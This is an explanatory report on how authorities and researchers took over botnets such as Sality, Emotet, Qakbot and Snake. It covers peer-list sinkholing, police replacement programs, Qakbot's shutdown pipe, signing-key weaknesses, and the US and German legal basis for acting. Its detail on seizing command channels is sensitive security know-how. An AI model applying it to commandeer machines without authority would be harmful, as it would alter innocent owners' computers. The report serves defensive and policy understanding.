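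In August 2026 the authorities acted against these addresses. CrowdStrike's account names seven from the last version 3 list and two from the last version 4 list. If version 3 still had the flaw, whoever controlled one of the seven could have sent the bots a removal tool instead of just taking the page offline. It is unclear whether the flaw remained, because CrowdStrike says the keys built into both versions verify "payload signatures", which could refer to the programs or only to the lists. CrowdStrike does not say whether the authorities considered sending a program.

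If the flaw was gone, CrowdStrike isolated bots that it had no means to command. If the flaw remained, the captors may have been able to command the older network and not done so. That network could have been most of the botnet, since version 3 accounted for about 90% of the addresses that Rossow and colleagues logged across the two networks in 2012.

### What it would take to close the gap

Even without a central authority to vouch for peers, an operator can let strangers join and prevent them from misleading the other bots. Necurs, another large botnet, did this by signing every reply between bots. MalwareTech's *Necurs.P2P* (2016) found that the Necurs protocol had no function for exchanging peers. A captor could therefore join the network but could not use it to spread sinkhole addresses.

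In exchange for this, Necurs went back to relying on central servers. The signed replies carried the addresses of the operator's control servers, or of directories that listed them, and the bots contacted those servers. A captor who could not exploit the peer lists could still target the servers. Sality's bots avoided relying on any server by accepting recommendations from unknown peers, and CrowdStrike used those recommendations to isolate them.

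CrowdStrike argues that Sality's operator could not have repaired the protocol. Sality spread by attaching itself to files, and nobody could update all the infected files already in circulation. A new version would have to compete with the old one for the same files, which would split the botnet in two.

The history of version 4 supports this. The operator released it in late 2010 with a stronger key and signed programs, but it never replaced version 3. Two years later version 4 had only about a tenth as many addresses as version 3, and both networks were still running in August 2026. The keys CrowdStrike published in 2026 are identical to those Falliere printed in 2011, so the operator had not changed them.

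Still, CrowdStrike's phrase "cannot be patched" goes too far. Sality was built to install programs, so before the operation its operator could have sent every connected bot a replacement with better rules for choosing peers. Infected files would still have started old bots, but the machines already in the network could have switched to the new version. The operator may not have thought this worth the effort. CrowdStrike estimates that the main payload of the past eight years, which redirected cryptocurrency payments, brought in at least $150,000. That might support one person living cheaply, but it gives little reason to rebuild a network that still worked. Once the bots were isolated, the operator could no longer send a replacement through the network.

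### Fifteen thousand machines or eleven million?

Reports of the operation gave very different figures for Sality's size. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) says it infected more than 11 million devices. Europol's figure was for internet addresses, as *International Operation Disrupts Sality P2P Botnet* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) correctly reports, and it covers the botnet's whole life. Torpig's addresses far outnumbered its machines in only ten days, and over two decades the gap could be very large.

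| Figure | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| More than 15,000 | Infected machines, according to CrowdStrike | August 2026 |
| Up to 1 million | Infected machines, according to Europol | The botnet's peak |
| About 1 million | Addresses logged by Rossow and colleagues, both networks together | One day in November 2012 |
| More than 11 million | Different addresses, according to Europol | The botnet's whole life |

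CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* separates these figures properly and says that the two larger ones from Europol describe historical reach. Even the peak figure of a million machines may be too high, because it is close to the number of addresses that researchers saw each day in 2011 and 2012. Falliere also saw more than a million addresses a day but estimated that only hundreds of thousands of computers were infected.

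The figure for what the captors took, 15,000, comes from CrowdStrike. The Justice Department gave no number. Sality bots did not normally send each other an identifier, and CrowdStrike does not explain in its account how it told one machine from another.

Whatever the exact number, the captors took a small remnant of the old botnet. The method is still interesting because it worked against the same protocol that the 2013 attempt had failed to overcome. But nobody has shown that it would have worked as smoothly on a network of several hundred thousand machines, with thousands of super peers recommending one another. In 2011, Falliere counted 8,000 to 10,000 active super peers in version 3 alone.

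### Glassworm and the record that nobody can erase

Glassworm's operators tried to avoid capture by using channels that belonged to other people. The malware stole passwords and access keys from software developers and gave its operators remote control of their computers. TechRadar lists four command channels:

- entries on the Solana blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep in common
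- the shared directory of BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network
- the titles of events in Google Calendar
- ordinary rented servers.

CrowdStrike and its partners struck all four channels at once on 26 May 2026 because, the company explained, the operators could have used any surviving channel to rebuild quickly. GameOver Zeus had posed the same problem with two channels.

Companies can take down two of the four channels. A hosting company can switch off a rented server, and Google can delete a calendar event or close the account that created it. But no company or court can erase a blockchain entry once the network has accepted it, so taking down that channel must mean something other than removing the record.

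Necurs illustrates what else can be attacked. Some of its ordinary control servers had names recorded on Namecoin, another blockchain. The bots could not read those names directly, so they relied on particular lookup servers, whose addresses the operator sent them. The Namecoin record was permanent, but the lookup servers and the control servers could be seized.

If Glassworm's entries worked in a similar way, the partners had three options. They could have shut down the servers to which the entries led, which is the simplest method but lasts only until the operators write an entry with a new address. They could have asked the companies that give programs access to Solana to refuse the bots' requests, which works only if the bots cannot switch to another company. Or they could have obtained the secret key with which the operators wrote their entries. This would have been the strongest option,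 because the partners could then have added an entry pointing to a sinkhole. It is unclear which of these they used, and therefore how firmly they closed the channel.

BitTorrent's directory raises a similar difficulty, since millions of other people's programs may be using it and nobody can simply turn it off. An older precedent is the Storm botnet, which appeared in 2007 and used the directory of a file-sharing network called Overnet. Its bots looked for orders under labels they computed from the time. Rossow and colleagues recount how researchers worked out the labels in advance and placed their own machines at the points in the directory where the bots would look. The bots then failed to find their control server, while the rest of the directory kept working.

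## Ordering captured bots to remove themselves: Emotet and Qakbot

The people who captured Sality cut off its bots but sent them no program to run. Police went further with Emotet and Qakbot. In January 2021 they sent Emotet's bots a replacement program that reported to police servers and disabled itself three months later. In August 2023 the FBI took over Qakbot's relays and sent its bots a command to shut down. The bots in both operations carried out these orders because they arrived by the same route as the operators' commands.

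Emotet and Qakbot were both loaders, programs used to install other malware on the machines they infect. Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details, and its operators later charged other criminals for installing malware through it. KrebsOnSecurity (2021) names Trickbot, which steals bank details, and Ryuk, which encrypts a victim's files for ransom, as the most notable malware installed this way.

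### Two botnets with the same layout

Emotet and Qakbot each had three tiers of servers, and Emotet's operators gave their orders from the third. Emotet's first tier consisted mostly of web servers whose owners apparently didn't know they had been hacked, according to an FBI agent's affidavit for the US Department of Justice's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021). Qakbot used infected computers as its first tier.

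Each bot carried a list of first-tier addresses. An Emotet bot had dozens and tried them in turn about every fifteen minutes. A Qakbot bot had 10 to 20 and tried them every one to four minutes, according to the US Department of Justice's warrant application (2023).

These were numerical addresses, so nobody could buy them in advance as the Santa Barbara group had done with Torpig's domain names. Emotet's addresses also changed constantly, according to *Gefangen im Netz* (Bertram, 2022), slides by a Frankfurt prosecutor who worked on the case. Seizing relays one at a time would have achieved little, so in both cases the police worked their way up to the servers behind them.

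### How the police got in

The German investigation of Emotet began in August 2018, according to BornCity's *German BKA initiate a takedown of Emotet malware infrastructure* (2021), which summarises a statement by the German federal police, the BKA. Bertram recounts that the investigation started with a tip to the BKA about a server in Brazil that distributed malware connected with Emotet and whose log files anyone could read. The logs pointed to a server in Germany, which turned out to be a dead end, but the BKA's analysis of the malware produced better leads, and investigators then tapped the traffic of many other servers.

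Dutch police opened their own investigation in July 2019 after a warning from the United States. Two of the officers later described it to the Dutch trade magazine Computable. The police exchanged technical findings with security companies and with Cryptolaemus, a group of specialists who tracked Emotet and shared what they learned online. By April 2020 the police had a good picture of the whole network. It had hundreds of servers, and the operators had divided the bots into three groups, each with its own servers and encryption keys. A bot from one group could not communicate with the servers of another, so anyone who took over one group would have had no control over the other two.

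At this stage the Dutch police could only watch. They could often see that criminals had a way into a company's network some time before anyone installed ransomware there. Warning the company might have exposed the investigation, but staying silent would have left the company open to attack. The police decided to warn companies as quickly as possible through covert channels.

In September 2020 the operators moved two of their three main control servers from Russia to the Netherlands. Dutch law allows the police to hack servers on Dutch territory under strict conditions, and the police broke into these two at night, when the operators were less active. The officers told Computable that dozens of police experts took part. Once inside, the police could see how the operators ran the botnet, from starting new campaigns to collecting stolen passwords.

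The sources are less clear about how the police dealt with the third main server. It was outside the Netherlands, according to the Dutch police statement reproduced by Privacy-Web. The BKA said that a search in Ukraine had allowed investigators to take control of the infrastructure from one of the suspected operators, and this may have included the third server. The FBI agent wrote only that foreign police had access to "some" of the second- and third-tier servers.

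Much less is public about how the FBI got into Qakbot. In the warrant application, the FBI stated that it had access to much of the infrastructure, including computers used by the operators, but did not explain how it gained that access. Records on one of those computers showed that the operators received fees from about $58 million in ransoms between October 2021 and April 2023. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) reports that, according to an FBI official, investigators also reached the online panel that criminals used to monitor and control the bots.

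Capturing Emotet and Qakbot took more effort than capturing Torpig. The Emotet investigation lasted more than two years and involved police from several countries, and the Dutch part depended on the operators' decision to move their servers.

### The program that replaced Emotet

On about 26 January 2021, police replaced the Emotet program on the servers from which the bots fetched their updates. According to the Dutch police, the update was on the central servers in the Netherlands. Hasherezade and Segura, who analysed the file for the security company Malwarebytes, cite a press report that the BKA was behind it. The accounts of the Dutch officers and the FBI agent together give the following sequence:

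1. Dutch and German police built control servers of their own.
2. The Dutch team locked the operators out of the captured servers.
3. Police put their own file in the place where the bots looked for updates.
4. Each bot fetched the file at its next scheduled update and installed it over the old program.
5. The new program, which had different encryption keys and a different list of servers, began reporting to the police.
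6. Police could then switch off the operators' old servers.

The old servers had to keep running until the bots had fetched the file. If the police had unplugged them sooner, every infected machine would have kept the original Emotet, with the operators' keys and list of addresses. Anyone who still had those keys and could get a server running again at one of those addresses might have regained control of the bots.

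The police servers forwarded nothing and recorded the address of each machine that contacted them, so that someone could warn its owner. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) called this redirection "a unique and new approach". It was only partly new, since the FBI had sent "stop" orders to Coreflood's bots in 2011, but replacing the bot with a police version went much further.

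The police version was largely Emotet. Hasherezade and Segura found that it contained a typical Emotet program, with the usual obfuscation to hinder analysis, along with a removal routine set for a later date. Until that date, the file installed itself under a random name, set itself to start with Windows and contacted its server much as the original did.

The police file also reached people who were not yet infected in January. Emotet spread through documents attached to emails, and opening one after the takeover could still download and install the program. Hasherezade and Segura recorded one such infection, in which the computer downloaded the police file and then contacted a police server. The police had taken control of new bots as well as existing ones.

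### 25 April 2021

While it ran, the file repeatedly compared the computer's clock with a date in its code, 25 April. The code counted months from zero, so 3 meant April. The researcher who first noticed the check read the date as 25 March, and early reports repeated the mistake.

SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* says the malware was removed at 1 p.m. by each computer's own clock. Infected computers therefore did not all remove it at once, and one with the wrong date could remove it early or late.

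To survive a restart, Emotet installed itself as a Windows service if it had administrator rights. A service is a program that Windows runs in the background. Otherwise, Emotet added itself to the programs that start when the user logs in. The police file deleted the service and the start-up entry, tried to move itself to a folder for temporary files, then stopped running.

The move failed because of a small programming mistake. The police file got an unused file name from Windows, but with a setting that also made Windows create an empty file under that name. When the police file tried to move itself there, the name was already taken, so the file stayed where it was, though nothing would start it again. Bertram notes that the operators' own program file also stayed on the machines, in quarantine.

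The police have never given a direct reason for waiting three months. When SearchSecurity asked, a BKA spokesperson pointed to the agency's January statement. In it, the BKA said it had redirected the bots to secure evidence and to identify affected machines so their owners could clean them fully, but it did not say why it chose 25 April.

Others have suggested that the delay was meant to leave time to look for other malware. A computer with Emotet was quite likely to have something worse as well, and a running copy of Emotet was the easiest sign to look for. AUSCERT, an Australian computer security response team, describes the delay as a window for finding whatever other criminals had installed. In a ZDNet interview that appears in Zeus News' *Authorities plan to mass-uninstall Emotet from infected hosts on April 25, 2021*, Randy Pargman urged companies to search their networks before that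 date, because such searches would be harder afterwards. Hasherezade and Segura offer much the same explanation. It fits the BKA's stated aim, and the delay added little risk because the operators could no longer use the redirected bots.

### Turning Qakbot's relays

The FBI planned to take Qakbot from the middle. In the warrant application, it laid out four steps:

1. Identify the current first-tier relays.
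2. Contact each relay from an FBI computer, using Qakbot's own commands and encryption keys, and tell it to install a new relay module. This module contained a new key, which would make it impossible for the operators to communicate with the relay.
3. Tell the relays to forward everything to an FBI server instead of the operators' second tier.
4. When an ordinary bot called in through a relay, tell it to download the uninstaller.

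The second step had to come before the third because a relay that still accepted the operators' key would also have accepted an order to go back to their servers. Once the key had been changed, the operators could not cancel the FBI's instructions, even if they noticed what was happening.

Ordinary bots needed no change. They contacted the same relays from the same lists and received an order that, as far as they could detect, came from the usual source. The relays were victims' computers too, and the FBI presumably had to leave Qakbot running on them until other bots had made contact.

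The application describes a plan, and outsiders have confirmed some parts of it better than others. The US Department of Justice's later announcement, *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, confirms that the FBI redirected the traffic through its own servers and told infected computers to download the uninstaller. Eckardt's *QakBot Takedown Payload Analysis* (2023) and Secureworks' *Law Enforcement Takes Down Qakbot* describe the uninstaller based on copies that the botnet sent out.

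The evidence for the change of keys on the relays is weaker, because neither analysis covers the new relay module. But Secureworks, which had long monitored Qakbot's servers, saw the operators' systems stop responding at about the time the uninstaller appeared, and saw replacements for some of them. Police also seized more than 50 servers, according to KrebsOnSecurity. So the operators lost their servers anyway, and the new key would mainly have stopped them from connecting new servers to the old relays.

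Emotet's bots were more firmly locked against their former operators than Qakbot's. Every Emotet bot that took the police file received new keys and a new list of servers. With Qakbot, the planned change of keys applied only to the relays. A Qakbot bot that missed the uninstaller still had its old keys and server list, so it stayed out of the operators' reach only as long as they controlled no working server on that list. Eckardt considered such a bot fairly harmless because it would find either no working server or one run by the police.

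### How the uninstaller stopped Qakbot

Secureworks first saw the uninstaller at 23:27 UTC on 25 August 2023. The program was only about 11 kilobytes, and Eckardt found that it was built on 16 August. It relied on two of Qakbot's own functions.

The first was command 42 in Qakbot's protocol, which made a bot run code inside its own process. The FBI's server used this command to send the uninstaller.

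The second was an internal shutdown message. The parts of Qakbot on one machine communicated through a named pipe, a private channel that Windows provides between programs. Qakbot computed the pipe's name from the computer's name, the disk volume's serial number and the user's name, so the name differed on each machine. The uninstaller repeated the computation, connected to the pipe and sent the message, which ended Qakbot's main process. Eckardt thinks the message was probably meant for updates, so that a newly installed version could shut down the old one.

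Stopping a malicious program is normally not enough, because it starts again with the computer. But to hide from antivirus software, Qakbot deleted its own file and start-up entry each time it started, and restored them only when it detected that the user was shutting down the computer. The shutdown message sent to the bots stopped Qakbot without restoring the file or the entry, so after the next restart there was nothing left to run.

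The Justice Department announced that Qakbot was "being deleted from victim computers". The uninstaller only stopped the program, which had already deleted its own file, so the result was much the same.

Eckardt found two situations in which this would fail. The uninstaller would crash on some older Windows computers because they lack a Microsoft software component it needed. Order 42 was also introduced only in November 2022, and older versions of Qakbot would reply to it with an error code. In Eckardt's tests, the server ignored the error and kept sending the same order. Eckardt doubted that many of these versions could still reach the servers, since their lists of relays would be out of date.

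The FBI wrote in its application that it had tested both files extensively and reviewed their source code to make sure they would not harm the victims' computers. The tests were presumably meant to detect damage to other software. If a file crashed on an old version of Windows, the victim's computer would still be infected but no worse off than before.

### How many machines

The best-known figures for both operations count the machines that police identified, and press reports have often treated them as the number cleaned. The available numbers are as follows:

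| | Emotet | Qakbot |
|---|---|---|
| Machines identified worldwide | About 1.6 million, April 2020 to January 2021 | About 700,000, September 2022 to June 2023 |
| Of these, thought to be currently infected and in the United States | Over 45,000 | About 200,000 |
| Machines redirected to police servers | More than 50,000 by April 2021 | No published figure |
| US machines that received the police file | About 2,000 by 19 February 2021 | No published figure |
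| Machines known to be cleaned | No published figure | No official figure; "tens of thousands" according to KrebsOnSecurity |

The figure of 1.6 million Emotet machines is about 32 times the 50,000 that were redirected. Part of the gap arises because the larger figure covers nearly ten months, during which many owners must have cleaned or replaced their computers. Police also identified these machines by their internet addresses, and the Torpig takeover showed how quickly one machine can appear under many addresses when providers reassign them.

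The US figures show a similar gap over a much shorter period. The FBI agent wrote that over 45,000 American computers appeared to be infected, yet only about 2,000, fewer than one in twenty, received the police file in the first three and a half weeks. Emotet bots looked for their servers every fifteen minutes, so a computer switched on for one working day had dozens of chances to receive the file. It seems unlikely that more than 40,000 infected computers stayed off throughout.

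More likely, many of the 45,000 were no longer infected, or were the same computers counted under several addresses. Some bots may also have lost contact before they could download the file. KrebsOnSecurity reported that the number of Emotet control servers known to be online fell from 98 to 20 within days. A bot could not download anything if every server on its list was offline.

SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* reported that Emotet was being removed from "roughly one million computers" in April 2021, about twenty times the number the BKA had redirected nine days earlier. The million probably comes from the police estimate of how many machines Emotet had infected. Only machines with the police file could run the removal routine, so the true number is probably much closer to 50,000. Bertram still gave the figure as "more than 50,000" in July 2022.

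WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021) also noted some doubt about whether the removal covered machines in the United States. The FBI's affidavit describes the new keys and list of servers but does not mention removal. But if the American machines received the same file as the others, the date check would have worked on them too.

The Qakbot figure of 700,000 may be a better count of machines than the Emotet figure, since the FBI could see the operators' panel, which may have listed bots by an identifier. The FBI did not explain its method. KrebsOnSecurity gave no source for "tens of thousands" of cleaned machines, but the number is plausible because the identified machines had been infected at some point in nine months, and the FBI could reach only those still infected and switched on during the two weeks it had requested for distributing the uninstaller.

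### What stayed on the machines

The police files stopped Emotet and Qakbot from installing more malware, but did not remove the malware they had already installed. The US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* states this limitation, and the department repeated it for Qakbot two and a half years later. KrebsOnSecurity warned in 2021 that owners might have to rebuild their computers completely.

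SecurityWeek noted that Qakbot was one of the programs criminals had distributed through Emotet. Removing Emotet from a computer in April 2021 could therefore have left Qakbot running, possibly until the FBI's operation in 2023. The Shadowserver Foundation, which helped notify Qakbot's victims, warned that their machines might still belong to other botnets after Qakbot was removed.

Removing the bots also could not recover what they had already stolen, but access to the servers helped the police warn people. The Dutch police found 600,000 email addresses with passwords among Emotet's data and set up a website where anyone could check an address. The US authorities recovered more than 6.5 million stolen passwords and other login details from Qakbot and passed them to two similar services. The Torpig researchers had needed introductions before banks would take their lists, whereas by 2021 the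 police could let victims check for themselves.

### What a signature check would have stopped

Signatures had kept Conficker's defenders from giving orders to its bots. The police who took over Emotet and Qakbot were able to give orders, although at least one of the two botnets also used signatures. Secureworks found that the new Qakbot servers needed a certificate that could sign messages before they could interact with the bots, and concluded that whoever ran the servers had obtained one.

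A signature cannot show whether the person who holds the secret key is the original operator or a police officer who has copied it. Its value as a defence therefore depends on what the captor has taken:

| What the captor holds | What the captor can do to bots that check signatures |
|---|---|
| Only the meeting point | Withhold orders |
| A server that stores updates signed elsewhere | Withhold updates, or repeat old ones if the bots accept them |
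| A server that signs orders automatically | Give any order that server can sign, while holding it |
| The signing key and a route to the bots | Give any order from any server |

Conficker's defenders were in the first position. The FBI was in the last position with Qakbot, if Secureworks is right about the certificate. It went through the operators' own servers, more or less as Rossow and colleagues had suggested.

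It is less clear whether Emotet's bots checked signatures. The FBI agent's affidavit mentions encryption keys but not signatures. The bots installed the police file, so either they did not check for a signature or the police supplied a valid one, which would not have been very difficult with access to the servers where the operators prepared updates.

The operators could have made these captures harder by keeping the signing key off the control servers. Police who broke into the servers would then have found only finished, signed files. They could still have isolated the bots but could not have signed a new program for them.

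That precaution suits a botnet that rarely sends orders, but it would have been awkward for Emotet and Qakbot. In 2019 about 200 new versions of malware a day appeared through Emotet, according to figures from the security company G DATA reported by Computable, and somebody would have had to carry each one to the separate computer for signing. Qakbot's operators sold access to other criminals, who sent their own instructions to bots that checked for orders every few minutes. A service like that more or less requires the servers to sign orders automatically, so anyone who takes over the servers could obtain the key, or at least use it.

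Using two keys would have given the Qakbot operators only limited protection. They could have let the servers sign everyday orders and kept a second key offline for updates to the bot itself. But the FBI sent its uninstaller through an everyday order to run a piece of code, not as an update. To block it, the operators would have had to require the offline key for every order that runs a program, which would cover nearly everything a loader does.

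The ability to run new programs on the bots made these botnets profitable, and it also made them useful to a captor. An operator with a trusted channel for sending programs can change what every bot does in a few hours and repair the bots when defenders find a weakness, as Torpig's operators did when they replaced the captured program through Mebroot. Whoever takes over that channel can use it to replace the operator's program. After January 2021, Emotet's operators still knew the protocol but lacked the keys to the bots the police had redirected.

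The new keys protected only machines that the police had reached, so other computers could still be infected. G DATA's *Emotet is back* (2021) reported new Emotet variants in November 2021. Security Affairs' *Leader of Qakbot cybercrime network indicted in U.S. crackdown* reports that Qakbot's alleged leader kept attacking companies until January 2025.

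## Why captors did less than they could: law and the risk of harm

The police who captured Emotet and Qakbot could have installed almost any program on tens of thousands of computers. Instead, they sent programs that disabled the malware and left nearly everything else alone. A criminal with the same access would have had no reason to stop there. A captor can therefore do more with a botnet than lawful takeovers have shown, at least when the bots accept the captor's orders.

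### Power held and power used

In the Qakbot case, the FBI asked the court for permission to send only two files, the relay module and the uninstaller, according to the US Department of Justice's warrant application. It also promised that its server would be a "dead end" that recorded each machine's address but not the content of its messages. The Santa Barbara researchers, by contrast, had kept the stolen data that Torpig's bots sent.

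The gap between what captors could do and what they did was wider with Snake, a spying tool of the FSB, Russia's security service. In *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for a Warrant*, FBI agent Forry (2023) told a New York court that Snake's operators could run any command on an infected computer and load any further program. Forry added that the FBI had studied infected computers with their owners' consent and built a tool, PERSEUS, that could impersonate the operators. The judge allowed the FBI to send only commands that made Snake overwrite vital parts of itself and shut down.

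The FBI's operation against the Snake malware did not close any security holes or look for other malware, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Disruption of the Snake Malware Network*. A captor who wanted to keep the computers would probably have done both, to shut out rivals and the former operators. The FSB had used Snake for nearly twenty years to steal documents from computers in at least 50 countries. The FBI could now send commands to Snake while posing as the FSB, so it could probably have stolen documents too.

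Some captors lacked the technical means to do more. Conficker's defenders had no signing key, and as far as anyone knows, neither did CrowdStrike when it isolated Sality. Without one, they could not have sent a removal tool that every bot would accept, even if the law had allowed it.

In two other FBI operations, it is unclear whether the bureau did less than it could. In 2018 the US Department of Justice sought to renew a warrant that let the FBI make computers infected with Joanap, malware used by North Korean hackers, connect to the bureau's own machines (US Department of Justice, 2018). It is unclear whether the FBI could also have given those computers orders. In March 2022 the FBI removed Cyclops Blink, malware run by Russian military intelligence, from the devices that controlled the botnet. The malware remained on thousands of ordinary bots, and the department told their owners to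 take further steps themselves (US Department of Justice, *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet*). The FBI may have lacked either the means or the permission to clean those bots.

Legal restraint is thus a good explanation for Emotet, Qakbot and Snake, but not for Conficker or Sality. Even for the first three, the evidence only concerns which orders the bots would obey. Testing and delivering a single shutdown order is much easier than running a captured botnet for months, which no police force tried.

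### Whose computer it is

Bots run on computers whose owners have usually done nothing wrong, and any command to a bot, even "stop", changes what happens on those computers.

US law makes it a crime to send a program or command that intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. Damage includes anything that leaves data or software less intact or less available, so deleting a file from someone's computer could count, even when the file is malware. Researchers and companies acting alone lack the authorisation that police get from a court. Hasherezade and Segura wrote of the Emotet file that sending code through a botnet, even with good intentions, has always been "a thorny topic".

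A captor who only buys a domain name largely avoids the legal problem of changing victims' computers, because the bots contact the domain by themselves. In a peer-to-peer botnet, though, even isolating the bots requires changing a list of peers stored on each victim's computer. The US Department of Justice therefore asked for a warrant to send new peer lists to the bots when it moved against the Kelihos botnet in April 2017.

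### How US authority grew

Between 2011 and 2026, US courts expanded what the government could do to a bot, from pausing it to deleting it without asking the computer's owner. The number of machines involved did not grow correspondingly.

| Operation | What the court allowed | Machines affected |
|---|---|---|
| Coreflood, April 2011 | Answering the bots from substitute servers and telling them to stop running | Hundreds of thousands controlled by the seized servers |
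| Snake, May 2023 | Ordering the malware on listed computers to disable itself permanently | 8 in the United States |
| PlugX, August 2024 to January 2025 | Deleting the malware from US computers | About 4,258 computers and networks |
| Gootloader, November 2026 | Removing the malware from servers | More than 100 servers |

Criminals used Coreflood, which had infected more than 2 million computers, to take over online banking sessions. The authorities seized control of the botnet and disabled its malware, a tactic that Route Fifty's *Justice, FBI bust 2 million-computer Coreflood botnet* (2011) described as new in the United States. Federal prosecutors in Connecticut also filed a civil complaint against 13 unnamed defendants. The US Department of Justice seized five control servers and 29 domain names, and a temporary restraining order let it replace the servers with its own. The department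 said the five servers controlled hundreds of thousands of computers, so the figure of 2 million probably includes computers infected earlier in the botnet's life. The court required the owner's permission to remove the malware from a computer, so without that permission the disabled malware stayed on the disk.

Warrants raised a geographical problem. A federal magistrate judge could normally authorise searches only within one judicial district, and a botnet's victims may live in dozens of them. An amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, in force since December 2016, lets one judge authorise remote searches across the country if three conditions hold:

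- The investigation concerns damage to computers under the main US hacking law.
- Someone has damaged the computers without authorisation.
- The computers are in five or more districts.

Infection counts as damage, so most large botnets easily meet these conditions. The rule lets a judge authorise searching, seizing and copying, but the passage quoted in the warrant applications does not mention changing anything on a computer. The FBI has fitted its orders into those terms. In the Snake case, Forry treated sending the disabling commands as a seizure of stored electronic information.

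Snake barely met the third condition, because its eight computers were in exactly five districts. *Russia's Snakes Got Deplaned* (2023), a post on the blog emptywheel, suggests that the FBI may have included two computers in South Carolina mainly to reach five. If so, the rule's threshold had little to do with how dangerous the malware was or how risky the remedy might be.

Hackers paid by the Chinese government created the PlugX malware, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia found the server that controlled the infected computers, and French police had taken over the infrastructure by July 2024, as Courthouse News reports. The malware had a built-in command to delete itself. The FBI tested that command and obtained nine successive warrants to use it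 on American computers, the last of which expired on 3 January 2025.

The FBI removed the Gootloader malware from servers that spread it. Criminals had planted it on hacked websites, used it to infect visitors and sold access to ransomware groups. The US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) counts at least 25,000 infected computers since 2018 but reports removal only from the servers. The Shadowserver Foundation worked with internet providers to warn the owners of infected systems. The removal was part of a wider action, against three kinds of malware, which disrupted 235 servers and 257 domains (Greig, *DOJ*, 2026).

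### Orders that crossed borders

A US warrant covers computers in the United States, but a botnet's computers may be anywhere. In the Snake operation, the FBI did not ask to send commands to computers abroad and left those computers to foreign governments. Another FBI operation, against routers that Russian military intelligence had hijacked, dealt only with "the U.S. portion" of the network, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*.

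The FBI was less strict about foreign computers with Qakbot. It asked the judge to authorise the search of American computers only, yet told the judge that computers "throughout the world" would download its file. It also planned to contact every relay, and the relays were in 63 countries. With Snake the FBI chose which computers to contact, whereas Qakbot's bots connected to the FBI's server. But the FBI could still have refused to send the file to foreign IP addresses, since it had already used IP addresses to estimate which bots were American.

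An FBI agent told a North Carolina court that foreign police, not the FBI, had put the Emotet file on an overseas server, and that American computers were downloading it from there. In the affidavit, filed by the US Department of Justice, the agent still asked for a warrant "out of an abundance of caution", in case a court decided that the FBI and the foreign police were in a "joint venture". US constitutional limits on searches don't normally bind foreign police acting alone, but they can apply when American agents take a substantial part. This was the fourth Emotet warrant the FBI had sought in about a month.

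German prosecutors had to build a legal basis from existing powers. Bertram describes a "hybrid" court order that combined seizure with the use of technical means and extended to newly discovered systems. The prosecutors also relied on "annex competence", the doctrine that an express power includes the lesser powers needed to use it. This may be why the BKA described the redirection as a way to secure evidence. At least one German commentator thought the agency had probably exceeded its authority.

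The German prosecutors requested legal assistance for the Dutch servers, and the Dutch police used what Bertram calls "legal hacking" under a new law. Bertram's slides give no separate legal basis for running the police program on a computer in a third country. The police would probably argue that they acted in the Netherlands, where they changed a file on a server, and that bots elsewhere fetched it as they had always done. Even so, the owner of a computer in Brazil would have had a foreign police program running on it.

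Germany has since written such powers into law. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), a government bill from June 2026, lets federal police forces read, delete or change data connected with an attack, even without the knowledge of those affected. It also makes the BKA responsible for averting serious attacks that it can only stop jointly with foreign authorities, as in the Emotet operation. *Germany reinforces cyber-attack defence* (2026) reports that the lower house of parliament approved the new powers in November, and dpa-AFX's *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* (2026) reports that the upper house then approved them too. The law gives German police a clearer legal basis in Germany, but it cannot make an intrusion lawful under another country's rules.

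### The case against giving orders

The most practical worry is that an order will break something important. The Torpig researchers sent no new settings partly because they could not predict the effect on, for example, a hospital server. Their example was realistic, because Bertram lists university hospitals and doctors' practices among the places malware has affected in Germany.

The police answer that they test their files first and use functions already built into the malware. The FBI sent commands to the Snake malware in a protocol that only Snake could read, so an uninfected computer would have ignored them. Some changes are also reversible. The US Department of Justice said that when the FBI changed firewall rules on routers hijacked by the Moobot botnet, owners could undo the changes with a factory reset.

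Leaving the malware alone is risky too. An Emotet infection in 2017 disabled a North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks and cost more than $1.4 million. This risk is a strong argument for removing the malware when it is a loader that criminals are using to install ransomware. The argument is weaker once the captor has isolated the bots, because the malware can then do less damage and there is more time to ask owners for permission.

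Owners also learn of the operation only afterwards. For both Qakbot and Snake, the FBI asked to delay notice for up to thirty days. Forry argued that an early warning could reach Snake's operators, who might destroy evidence or use the malware to watch the FBI at work. That risk justifies a delay, but owners are also hard to find because the FBI often knows only an internet address. Forry planned to contact owners directly where possible, otherwise through their hosting company or internet provider, and to publish a notice online. Owners of computers cleaned of PlugX were to hear through their internet providers. The department announced this in January 2025, so someone whose computer the FBI cleaned the previous August may have waited five months to find out.

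The police also cannot assume that every owner would agree. During the Snake investigation, one American company refused to cooperate with the FBI and another would not allow continued monitoring, according to emptywheel. The best argument for acting without consent is that an infected computer also harms other people, who would remain exposed if its owner refused. Snake's relays, for example, carried documents stolen from foreign governments.

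Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a researcher who had tracked Snake's operators for years, objected that the FBI had lost a chance to keep watching them. emptywheel replied that the FBI had been watching the network since 2016. Both accept that a captor who disables a botnet loses a useful chance to watch it, so a captor who sends no orders for a long time may be holding back deliberately.

Another concern is that the methods will spread. In a statement on the German plans, Sven Herpig of the think tank interface urged the government to spell out the risks, including unintended damage and proliferation, before expanding its powers. The German bill requires the Bundespolizei, the border and railway police, to protect its tools against unauthorised use. A stolen copy of PERSEUS would be of limited use, because it works only on computers that already have Snake.

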